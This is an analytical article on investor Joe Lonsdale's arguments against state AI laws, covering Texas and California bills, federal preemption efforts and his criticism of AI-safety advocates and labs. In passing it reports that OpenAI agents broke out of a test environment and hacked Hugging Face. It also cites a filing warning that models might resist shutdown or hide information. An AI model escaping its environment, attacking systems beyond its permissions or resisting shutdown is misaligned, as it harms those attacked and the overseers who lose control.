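# Joe Lonsdale on AI regulation, AI safety advocates and state AI bills

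## Who Joe Lonsdale is and which AI laws he argues about

Joe Lonsdale is an American venture capitalist who founded the firm 8VC and co-founded Palantir Technologies, a software company that works for defense and intelligence agencies. He chairs the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Austin, Texas, that advises state lawmakers, and he hosts the podcast *American Optimist*. Since at least February 2025 he has argued in print against state laws on artificial intelligence. He thinks these laws will slow American companies down and help the largest of them.

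### Roles and financial interests

The firm biography, 8VC's *Joe Lonsdale*, says he founded Palantir in 2003. The encyclopedia entry *Joe Lonsdale* gives 2004, lists Peter Thiel and Alex Karp among the co-founders, and says Lonsdale left in 2009. His main business now is 8VC, which manages over $6 billion and invests in early-stage companies. He was also an early investor in Anduril, a defense technology company.

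In a talk that the Hoover Institution recorded in December 2024, Lonsdale sorted AI investments into five levels: chips, data centers, companies that build models, software for deploying models, and companies that apply AI to a service such as medical billing or insurance paperwork. He said most of what he was building was at the fifth level. His example was a health care billing company with margins of about 56%, in an industry where he said 15% to 25% was normal. At the fourth level, he had invested in Ollama, a tool that engineers use to run AI models. He advised against starting a new model company, and said Elon Musk was the only founder he would have backed to do it.

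Lonsdale is a small investor in Anthropic, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026), which gives no figure for his stake. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is an established developer of frontier models, the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models of their time. At the same event, Lonsdale said he was proud of the investment but attacked the company's approach to regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that many of Anthropic's early investors have ties to effective altruism, a movement for using evidence and reason to do the most good, whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Lonsdale is not known to have commented on effective altruism by name.

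These holdings give him conflicting financial interests. Companies that apply AI to services would save money if states did not regulate them, so his opposition to state bills fits his interest there. But if he is right that regulation protects the leading developers, the rules he opposes would make his Anthropic shares more valuable. That stake is small compared with his other business, though, and should not be given much weight.

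He discloses most of this. A note at the end of *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, an essay on his blog, describes him as an entrepreneur and investor in "many mission-driven AI companies" and adds that the Cicero Institute advises state lawmakers on draft AI bills. He also puts money into elections. Future Caucus lists him among the first funders of Leading the Future, a political network built around a super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

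### The Cicero Institute's work on AI

The Cicero Institute turns Lonsdale's opinions into advice for legislators, offering them research, a set of principles and a model bill. In February 2025 it published *Rejecting AI Planning*, a white paper by two of its staff (Jones and Meier, 2025). On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the institute urges states to adopt AI in their own offices "without imposing rules on private companies."

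*Guiding Principles for State AI Policy*, the Cicero Institute's fullest statement of what it wants, groups its recommendations under five headings. States should use AI to make government cheaper and quicker. They should remove rules that hinder new companies, for instance through "regulatory sandboxes", which let a company test a product under relaxed rules. Legislators should write the law themselves instead of handing rulemaking to agencies. They should rely on outcome-based laws, which punish a harmful result such as fraud, whatever tool caused it, and do not regulate how anyone builds AI. They should also watch for regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape its regulation for their own benefit.

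Cicero supports amending the criminal law so that prosecutors can charge people who use AI to make sexual images of children, and it accepts lawsuits over actual injuries. It objects to licenses for basic AI uses, requirements for extensive testing before release, and new agencies to oversee AI development. Cicero would have the state step in after harm has occurred, while several of the laws below impose duties on companies beforehand.

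### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and on January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new policy aimed for American leadership and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, called for an AI Action Plan.

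Neither order repealed any state law. A few weeks later, Lonsdale complained in an op-ed for Fox News (2025) that Trump had thrown out Biden's approach in Washington, but nonprofits were now carrying it into the state legislatures. A federal law could stop them through preemption, which means overriding or blocking state laws on the same subject. Lonsdale has backed one such proposal, and federal officials were still looking for a way to preempt state laws in September 2026, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

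### Colorado and the "high-risk" bills

Colorado passed SB 205 in May 2024. The law covers organizations' use of AI to make decisions about people. The law firm Foley (2024) wrote that many people consider it the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, and the legal blog Inside Global Tech describes it as an anti-discrimination law.

Two terms recur in these bills. A "high-risk" system is, roughly, one that makes or strongly influences an important decision about a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an insurance policy. "Algorithmic discrimination" means unlawful unequal treatment caused by using such a system. State legislators who favor these laws explained why in an open letter published by the privacy association IAPP. They expected Congress to do nothing, pointed out that the country still has no comprehensive data privacy law, and argued that consumers have a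 right to know when a consequential decision is being made.

In his op-ed against this family of bills, Lonsdale listed Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado as states with "near-identical" proposals and called both terms "fuzzy concepts" that would give regulators too much discretion. Not all of the bills became law. Virginia's legislature passed one, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Laws of this kind are also the most likely to affect Lonsdale's own companies, since a business that uses AI in insurance or health care may well be using a system that counts as high-risk.

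### Texas: HB 1709 and HB 149

Texas considered both approaches within six months. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 in December 2024. It would have required companies that developed, distributed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems would also have had to write impact assessments and tell consumers when they were dealing with such a system. The bill exempted small businesses. Lonsdale urged Texas lawmakers to follow their own instincts for small government while they were considering this bill.

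HB 1709 did not pass. Capriglione introduced a replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026. HB 149 drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies. Instead, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, to infringe constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material. A company whose hiring software happens to reject more applicants from one racial group would have been a natural target of HB 1709, but under HB 149 an unequal result is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

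Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before any lawsuit. HB 149 also sets up a sandbox and an advisory council. Apart from the council, the act is close to what Cicero recommends, although its ban on building a system for a bad purpose can apply before anyone is harmed.

### California: SB 1047

California's legislators worried instead that a very powerful model might help someone kill large numbers of people or might do serious damage on its own. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to address that risk, and both houses had passed it by August 29, 2024. Inside Global Tech noted that the bill borrowed concepts from Biden's executive order.

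The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model and used enough computing power in doing so. Ordinary startups would not have come near these thresholds.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be fully shut down, and adopt a written safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits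 with little human oversight; and other harms as grave. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026 and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

The liability provisions would have let the attorney general seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the definition of a covered model.

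Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

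No known statement by Lonsdale mentions SB 1047 by name. The closest reference is in Cicero's principles, where a footnote to the advice to examine every bill for possible misuse cites an essay on the lessons of SB 1047.

### California: SB 53

Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It is mostly about disclosure. According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) page, it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for defining a frontier model but drops the cost test. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

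Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The act protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

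SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's compulsory audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers, for whom that is a small sum. SB 53 also overrides rules on the same subject that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025. The act yields to any federal law that preempts it.

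The law had an early test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Under the act, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it.

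California was still deciding how to implement the act in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined its options. New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws by then, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may now go further, as its attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

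## His case against state AI bills

Lonsdale made his case in two 2025 pieces: a February op-ed for Fox News attacking the states' "high-risk" bills, and an essay from around the middle of the year, *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, supporting a federal block on state AI laws. He argues that the harms legislators worry about are already illegal, that no regulator knows enough to govern AI, and that large companies end up controlling regulation. He adds that fifty sets of rules cost startups more than large companies, that the Constitution makes regulating AI the job of Congress, and that delay helps China. His argument about costs is fairly strong against the high-risk bills but much weaker against SB 1047, which applied only to the most expensive models.

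### Harms that are already illegal

The op-ed points out that defamation, fraud and revenge porn are illegal whether or not they involve AI. Where the law has a gap, as with synthetic sexual images, Lonsdale thinks a state can amend its criminal code without setting up a new agency. In the essay, he accepts that states will keep prosecuting crimes and letting people sue, but he objects to "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI".

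States were already passing the kind of laws he accepts. MultiState's weekly update on state legislation, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), listed new laws against sexual deepfakes in Rhode Island and laws on sexual deepfakes and deepfake fraud from Connecticut and Pennsylvania.

But people can sue only over a harm they know about. Discrimination in hiring is illegal with or without AI, yet an applicant rejected by a program usually cannot tell how it scored anyone else, or even that a program made the decision. The notices and impact assessments in the high-risk bills were meant to supply that missing information. Neither of Lonsdale's pieces addresses this problem.

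### His test applied to four laws

Lonsdale would let states pass "outcome based" laws. His example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which treats an artist's voice as a personal attribute and lets people sue over its misuse in AI-generated content. He is not known to have applied the test to HB 1709, HB 149 or SB 1047, so the table's results for those three are inferences from it.

| Law | When a company is liable | Result under his test |
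|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | After someone misuses a person's voice | Passes, as Lonsdale says himself |
| Texas HB 149 | When it builds or deploys a system intending a listed harm | Mostly passes, though no harm need have occurred |
| Texas HB 1709 | When it fails to take reasonable care against discrimination or to write the required documents | Fails |
| California SB 1047 | When it breaks safety duties that begin before training | Fails |

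The two Texas bills show a weakness in the test. Under HB 1709, a company could be liable for a discriminatory effect even if it could prove it never intended it, according to a critic's analysis republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. HB 149 requires intent. Taken literally, "outcome-based" therefore describes this part of HB 1709 better than it describes HB 149.

Lonsdale seems instead to draw the line at bills that require companies to do anything before harm occurs. According to the same analysis, HB 1709 would have required developers to write reports on high-risk systems, and companies using those systems to complete a separate impact assessment for every use. They would have had to revise these documents whenever a model changed substantially, which can happen almost monthly for a frontier model. A new Texas council could also have issued binding rules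 on "ethical" AI development. The analysis called HB 1709 more aggressive than SB 1047, partly because it covered models of any size or cost.

SB 1047's penalties for deaths and property damage would pass that test, but its safety protocols, audits and limits on release would not. This suggests that Lonsdale would have opposed the bill, though no direct statement confirms it. Lonsdale's *Sitemap* (2024), the index of his blog and podcast for the year California debated the bill, contains no title that mentions it. He interviewed Guillaume Verdon of the e/acc movement, which advocates faster AI development, but the interview is weak evidence of his view on SB 1047.

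### The case for acting before harm occurs

Supporters of early rules start with how large the harm could be. In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode Justice warned that the most powerful models might help create bioweapons or crash critical infrastructure. Punishing the developer afterward would not help the people killed. The damage could also exceed what the developer could pay, which would make the threat of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent than it should be. Newsom agreed on this point, though he vetoed the bill.

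Early rules can also bring out information that only insiders have, by protecting employees who disclose it. A law that applies only after an injury offers no such protection. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that former OpenAI employees had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan helped add whistleblower protections to SB 1047, arguing that employees must be able to report dangerous practices without fear of retaliation.

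States also have a practical reason to act, since Congress has not. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted in October 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. A commenter on Lonsdale's essay cited an older precedent, Illinois's protection of biometric data while Congress lagged. In *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*, Hendrix (2026) described Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, urging legislators not to accept the industry's case against regulation.

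These arguments are strongest for catastrophic risks and weaker for the high-risk bills, because a court can compensate someone who wrongly lost a job or a loan. A duty to tell people when software has been used to evaluate them would also partly solve the problem of hidden harm, and would cost much less than an assessment for every use.

### Hayek, Stigler and control of the regulator

Lonsdale's next argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among many people. In the op-ed, Lonsdale extends this "knowledge problem" to AI, arguing that an agency writing detailed rules for such a complex and changing system will get many of them wrong.

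This is a good objection to the council in HB 1709, which could have set standards for the whole state. It is weaker against rules that leave the judgment to the company. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, on the blog thezvi, a supporter of the bill wrote that its safeguards mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The developer, who knows the model best, would have written that policy. Hayek's argument also applies to Congress, which has no better access to scattered knowledge than a state legislature. If nobody knows the right rules in advance, that is some reason to let states try different ones.

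Lonsdale quotes the University of Chicago economist George Stigler on regulatory capture, and thinks vague laws make it easier. A rich company can pay people to interpret an ambiguous rule and lobby over its details, which its smaller rivals can't afford to do.

Lonsdale also worries about who would run a new agency. He says progressives have spent years building organizations whose staff are ready to move into such agencies, while conservatives never trained regulators who would defend free markets. This worry is in some tension with Stigler's theory, which supports only the worry that industry will capture the agency. Either could happen, but activists running an agency might be hostile to Google, and they would be disappointed if Google captured it.

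### Fifty rulebooks and who pays for them

Opponents of state AI laws call them a "patchwork" because they differ from state to state. Lonsdale gives the example of a medical startup that might not bother to hire lawyers in dozens of states, while Amazon and Google will. Understanding a law doesn't cost a small company much less than a large one. If checking a product against one state's rules costs $20,000, checking it against twenty states' rules would cost $400,000. That is a fifth of annual revenue for a startup that earns $2 million a year, but a trivial sum for Google.

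Several of his allies make the same point. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Lonsdale in *Inside the White House and the AI Race* that a patchwork of state laws would hold back new companies and entrench established ones. Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" to a House committee in *Adam Thierer Testimony*.

The burden depends on how many bills pass and whom they cover. Lonsdale cites more than 1,000 state bills in a year, which is consistent with MultiState's count of 1,071 for the 2025 session. But that count includes every bill related to AI, even deepfake laws of the sort he supports, and many bills never become law. By his own estimate, only "dozens" copied European rules.

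Some of these bills also exempted small companies, but Lonsdale argued in the op-ed that "compliance drag" protects the technology giants even if a bill exempts certain startups. He did not explain how the drag works, but HB 1709 suggests how it might. A small company selling hiring software to a bank might be exempt, but the bank would still have to assess the software and would want documents from its supplier. The startup would also face the full rules once it outgrew the exemption. Open-source models are ones that anyone can download and adapt. The analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation called the exemption for their developers close to nonsensical, because it depended on how other people used the model, which the developer could not control.

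The reply is weaker for SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill's requirements were "not onerous", partly because of the cost threshold. A company that bought access to a model covered by the bill would not have had to write a safety protocol. The thresholds left nearly all startups outside the bill, but Local News Matters reported that more than 130 founders still signed a letter with Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

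Lonsdale goes further and says the largest technology companies are "thrilled" at the idea of a patchwork that only they can afford. But Meta and Google both wrote to lawmakers against SB 1047, and Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Their opposition does not disprove his claim, since SB 1047 applied mainly to companies of their size, and a company can fight a law that singles it out and still benefit from paperwork required of everyone. However, Lonsdale offers no evidence that Google or Amazon wants fifty sets of rules.

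OpenAI has worked at both the state and federal levels. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company's top strategist calls its state-by-state approach "reverse federalism", while its president helps fund a super PAC that campaigns for preemption. A more modest version of Lonsdale's claim is therefore easier to defend. Large companies can cope with a patchwork of state laws better than startups can, but some of their leaders are spending money to prevent one.

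### The Commerce Clause and China

The essay's constitutional argument rests on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Lonsdale compares AI to the early internet and writes that the country could not have tolerated the internet being legal in South Dakota and illegal in North Dakota.

The Commerce Clause does let Congress override state AI laws. But when Congress has not acted, courts judge state laws under the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm a16z, makes the case more fully. It argues that Congress should govern the national AI market, states should police harmful uses within their borders, and inaction by Congress does not entitle states to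 fill the gap with sweeping laws.

Even a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* describes the doctrine as a guidepost that does not block all state AI regulation. It discusses the balancing test courts use to weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. Lonsdale's internet example is also more extreme than the bills he opposes, which attached conditions to the sale and use of AI but did not ban it from a state. He is right that Congress could take over AI regulation, but the Constitution does not require it to.

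In a brief argument about China, he writes that Beijing would love to see American AI policy in a mess, but adds that his case would hold without China because AI promises medical breakthroughs, personalized education and higher productivity. He also says regulation has "all but killed the sector" in Europe. He gives no figures for that damage or for the delay he expects from state laws, so how much ground the United States would lose is unclear. *AI and Autocracy*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues instead that the greater danger is losing the public's trust by failing to regulate.

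### The 2025 proposal to block state laws

Lonsdale wrote the essay to support a provision Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the Republican budget package of 2025. The provision would have used federal modernization funds to encourage states not to regulate AI. Lonsdale described himself as "generally wary of increased power in D.C." and said he did not fully trust the wisdom of Congress. He backed the provision anyway because he thought a separate system in each state would do more harm to a new technology.

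He told readers that the block was narrow. He said states could still prosecute crimes and create new grounds for lawsuits over AI, outcome-based laws would generally survive, and the Senate had updated the wording to protect the ELVIS Act. The text that the House passed in May 2025 supports him on criminal law, since it exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty. It was stricter on civil law, protecting a general law that treated AI like comparable technology but not a new civil liability rule written only for AI. His wider claim therefore depended on the Senate's revisions. *AI and Autocracy* warned that such a block would override existing AI laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, and weaken oversight of automated decisions in housing, employment and health care.

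The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. *The AI backlash scares the hell out of me*, a newsletter from Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that favored preemption, identified Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator to vote against removal. So Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. The margin shows how little support the ten-year block had by the end, although some of the 99 might have accepted a narrower one.

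### Preemption after the Senate vote

Any later attempt through the normal legislative process would need Democratic votes. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and the most likely outcome was that nothing would pass.

In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to prepare a legislative proposal for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress. White House AI adviser David Sacks defended the policy with an argument very close to Lonsdale's. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) quoted Sacks as saying that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on startups.

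By June 2026 the White House was discussing a deal in which Congress would override some state AI laws in return for support on child online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). During the talks, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI. A broad preemption law could make that kind of investigation harder.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would stop states from "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little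 about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would help Lonsdale less than it appears to, because it could still allow state laws about how employers and insurers use AI models, the laws he attacked first.

Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote after the midterm elections that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed AI rules, while the administration still preferred a light touch and could veto them. A bill that preempts state laws will probably need to include some federal duties for developers to pass, and those duties will have to be light enough that Trump will sign it.

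## His criticism of AI safety advocates and AI companies

Lonsdale distrusts many of the people who ask for AI rules. He has claimed that activists built nonprofits that could take over new regulatory agencies, that China is turning Americans against AI, that OpenAI and people close to Anthropic pay for calls for regulation that would protect the leading companies, and that the people who run AI labs lack roots in traditional moral systems. The claim about OpenAI and Anthropic has the most evidence, although a bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 only partly fits it. He has offered no evidence for the claim about China. He has said very little about whether AI could cause human extinction.

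### Nonprofits and the Future of Privacy Forum

In his Fox News op-ed, Lonsdale predicted that "safety-ist" nonprofits would staff new AI agencies. Safetyism is his word for putting safety so far ahead of other goals that progress stops. His one example was the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on data privacy. He wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over fiscal years 2023 to 2025, and that FPF had described the grants on its website as supporting Biden's executive order on AI, then removed the reference. He also wrote that legislators connected to FPF had sponsored the high-risk bills he was attacking. In his essay on the Cruz provision, Lonsdale blamed "a network of crony NGOs", some of which had recently received federal money, for the dozens of bills based on European rules.

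If he is right, this is a serious complaint, because a nonprofit could use federal money to write one president's policy into state law, where it would stay in force after voters elected a president who opposed it.

But the op-ed does not show that this happened. Lonsdale linked the grants to Biden's order, not to work on any state bill, and FPF could have paid for that work with other money. Some of the grants were from fiscal year 2023, which ended a month before Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, so agencies cannot have committed that money to carry it out. Lonsdale also did not explain the sponsors' connection to FPF, which could mean that the group wrote their bills or only that they had attended its meetings. He included no response from FPF.

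FPF is also a poor example if Lonsdale's target is AI-risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and needs rules. The bills he connected to FPF deal with privacy and discrimination, while AI-risk advocates campaigned for a different kind of law, such as SB 1047. His claims about FPF, even if accurate, are not evidence about who funds the groups that worry about extinction.

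Lonsdale can hardly object to nonprofits drafting bills, since the Cicero Institute does the same. In *Palantir Co-Founder Reveals What's Actually Destroying America* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Zuby, he credited Cicero with getting 87 laws passed in the previous year. His objection must be to the public money. In *How to Dismantle the NGO Underground* (2025), he proposed that agencies publish every grant and every payment further down the chain, and that inspectors audit grants at random. The essay mentions neither AI nor FPF, but its disclosure rules would show what FPF did with the money, which is the main open question about the group. If Democrats refuse these terms, he wants Republicans to give tens of billions of dollars to nonprofits that share Republican values, until Democrats agree to end the practice.

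His prediction about who would staff a new agency has less support. He named no one who was waiting for such a job. Republicans control the Texas government and would have had a large say in appointments to any new state regulator.

### China and American distrust of AI

Bair interviewed Lonsdale for *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, published by the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. "Doomers" is the opponents' name for AI-risk advocates, but most of the conversation was about ordinary people's dislike of AI and the data centers that run it. Bair wrote that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers. Lonsdale said the "demonization" was "obviously, China spending a lot of money on TikTok". He told Zuby that China has "crazy information plots", though he was talking about how successful societies grow soft. He did not name a campaign, an account or a sum of money in either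 interview.

China has a plausible motive, because its companies compete with American ones, which would develop AI more slowly if local opposition kept them from building data centers. A foreign government can also spread a real grievance easily, since it doesn't have to invent one. But Lonsdale's claim that China is responsible for much of the opposition is a guess based on that motive without evidence that its government ran or paid for the videos, that many Americans saw them, and that the videos changed their minds.

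His own remarks point to simpler explanations. He told Bair that conservatives rightly distrust the technology platforms for censoring them, and that the left has long distrusted large companies that pursue profit. He accepted that data centers use a lot of energy and said their builders should supply their own power. He also wanted the centers far enough from homes that residents do not hear them every day. He thought only the worry about water was fake, because golf courses probably use more water and new data centers recycle theirs.

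He gave a similar account on the podcast *Uncapped*, according to a summary in Podcast Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI, Defense, and American Optimism*. He put support for AI at about 30% in the United States and 75% to 80% in China, and attributed the low American figure to fear for jobs and the bad reputation AI has inherited from social media. People who expect higher electricity bills, or whose jobs AI could do, have reason to worry even if they have never seen a Chinese video. Lonsdale seems to recognize this, since he told Bair that people have other reasons for distrust and "we should deal with those reasons".

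### Anthropic, OpenAI and the rules they want

Lonsdale made his sharpest attack on AI companies at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Brock reported that he criticized efforts by people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI to fund outside groups that call for stronger regulation. Lonsdale called what the two companies were pushing "very dangerous" and said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Earlier that month, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had urged the leading AI companies to slow work on their most advanced models. They warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival if safeguards did not keep up.

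Suspicion is reasonable when market leaders ask everyone to slow down. If all the companies slowed equally, the leaders would keep their lead and have more time to earn money from the models they already sell. According to Reason magazine, Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that new rules would be easier for Facebook to follow than for a smaller company.

Outside evidence partly supports what Lonsdale said about funding. Fortune (2025) described research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She argues that much of their money comes from a small group of donors in the effective altruism movement, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Many early Anthropic investors also have ties to that movement, so "people close to Anthropic" appear to fund such groups. The evidence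 on OpenAI is more mixed, because its president helps fund the campaign for preemption.

The donors' motives are harder to establish. A modest disclosure law might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, but a moratorium on advanced AI would stop the company from building its next product. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's share value would have no reason to pay for a campaign that could halt the company's growth. A wish to entrench Anthropic therefore explains support for light rules better than it explains support for a moratorium.

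Lonsdale fears that these ties will produce too much regulation, but some people who want much tougher measures also dislike them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain the industry and is too willing to hand the future over to AI.

On October 16, 2026, three weeks after the Austin event, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave a clearer view of what the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required model evaluators to have a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court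 that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft from a safety perspective and found it stronger than the main bill in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law.

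The draft shows Anthropic privately trying to write the rules for its own industry, which supports half of Lonsdale's charge. It doesn't fit well with the other half, that the company uses fear to obtain heavy regulation that smaller firms cannot survive. The draft preempted state laws, required no licenses for evaluators and made the government go to court before blocking a model. All three provisions are closer to what Lonsdale has asked for than to what the safety advocates wanted. Warnings about extinction may still have helped Anthropic get lawmakers to listen, but the company used their attention to propose fairly light rules.

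Anthropic also gives its warnings to investors, who have no vote on regulation. *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market listing papers that advanced AI could bring catastrophic or even existential risks, and that models might resist being shut down or hide information. Companies list every conceivable risk in such papers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this does not prove that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But a company that exaggerated the danger only to influence Congress would gain little by repeating it to potential investors.

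Lonsdale's dealings with Anthropic are friendlier than his speech in Austin suggests. At the same event he praised Amodei and said it was hard to second-guess the best-performing company of the last few years. A week later he released a podcast episode with two Anthropic technical staff, Sholto Douglas and Nicholas Marwell. Huxiu reported that they discussed job losses and the biological and cybersecurity risks of AI. They also said that any real slowdown would need worldwide coordination that countries could trust, and that the United States should not slow down alone while China continued. Lonsdale probably agrees with the last point, since he told Bair it would be "very dangerous for America" to fall far behind other countries.

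### The beliefs of the people who run AI labs

Lonsdale criticized the character of AI leaders before he criticized their lobbying. In *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, a podcast episode with Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, he said that many people building AI have "no grounding" in the principles of Western civilization, and warned that the wrong ideas could lead society into an authoritarian dystopia. He repeated the point to Bair in more religious terms. Lonsdale, who is Jewish, was speaking of his respect for Christianity when he called the heads of the labs "very unsympathetic characters" who talk excitedly about everything changing, and said they were "not rooted in these traditional systems".

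He named no one and gave no example of a decision that a more traditional person would have made differently. His praise for Amodei shows that he does not think badly of every lab leader. A company's conduct is easier to judge than its founder's beliefs, because outsiders can check whether it publishes its safety tests, keeps its promises and reports its accidents.

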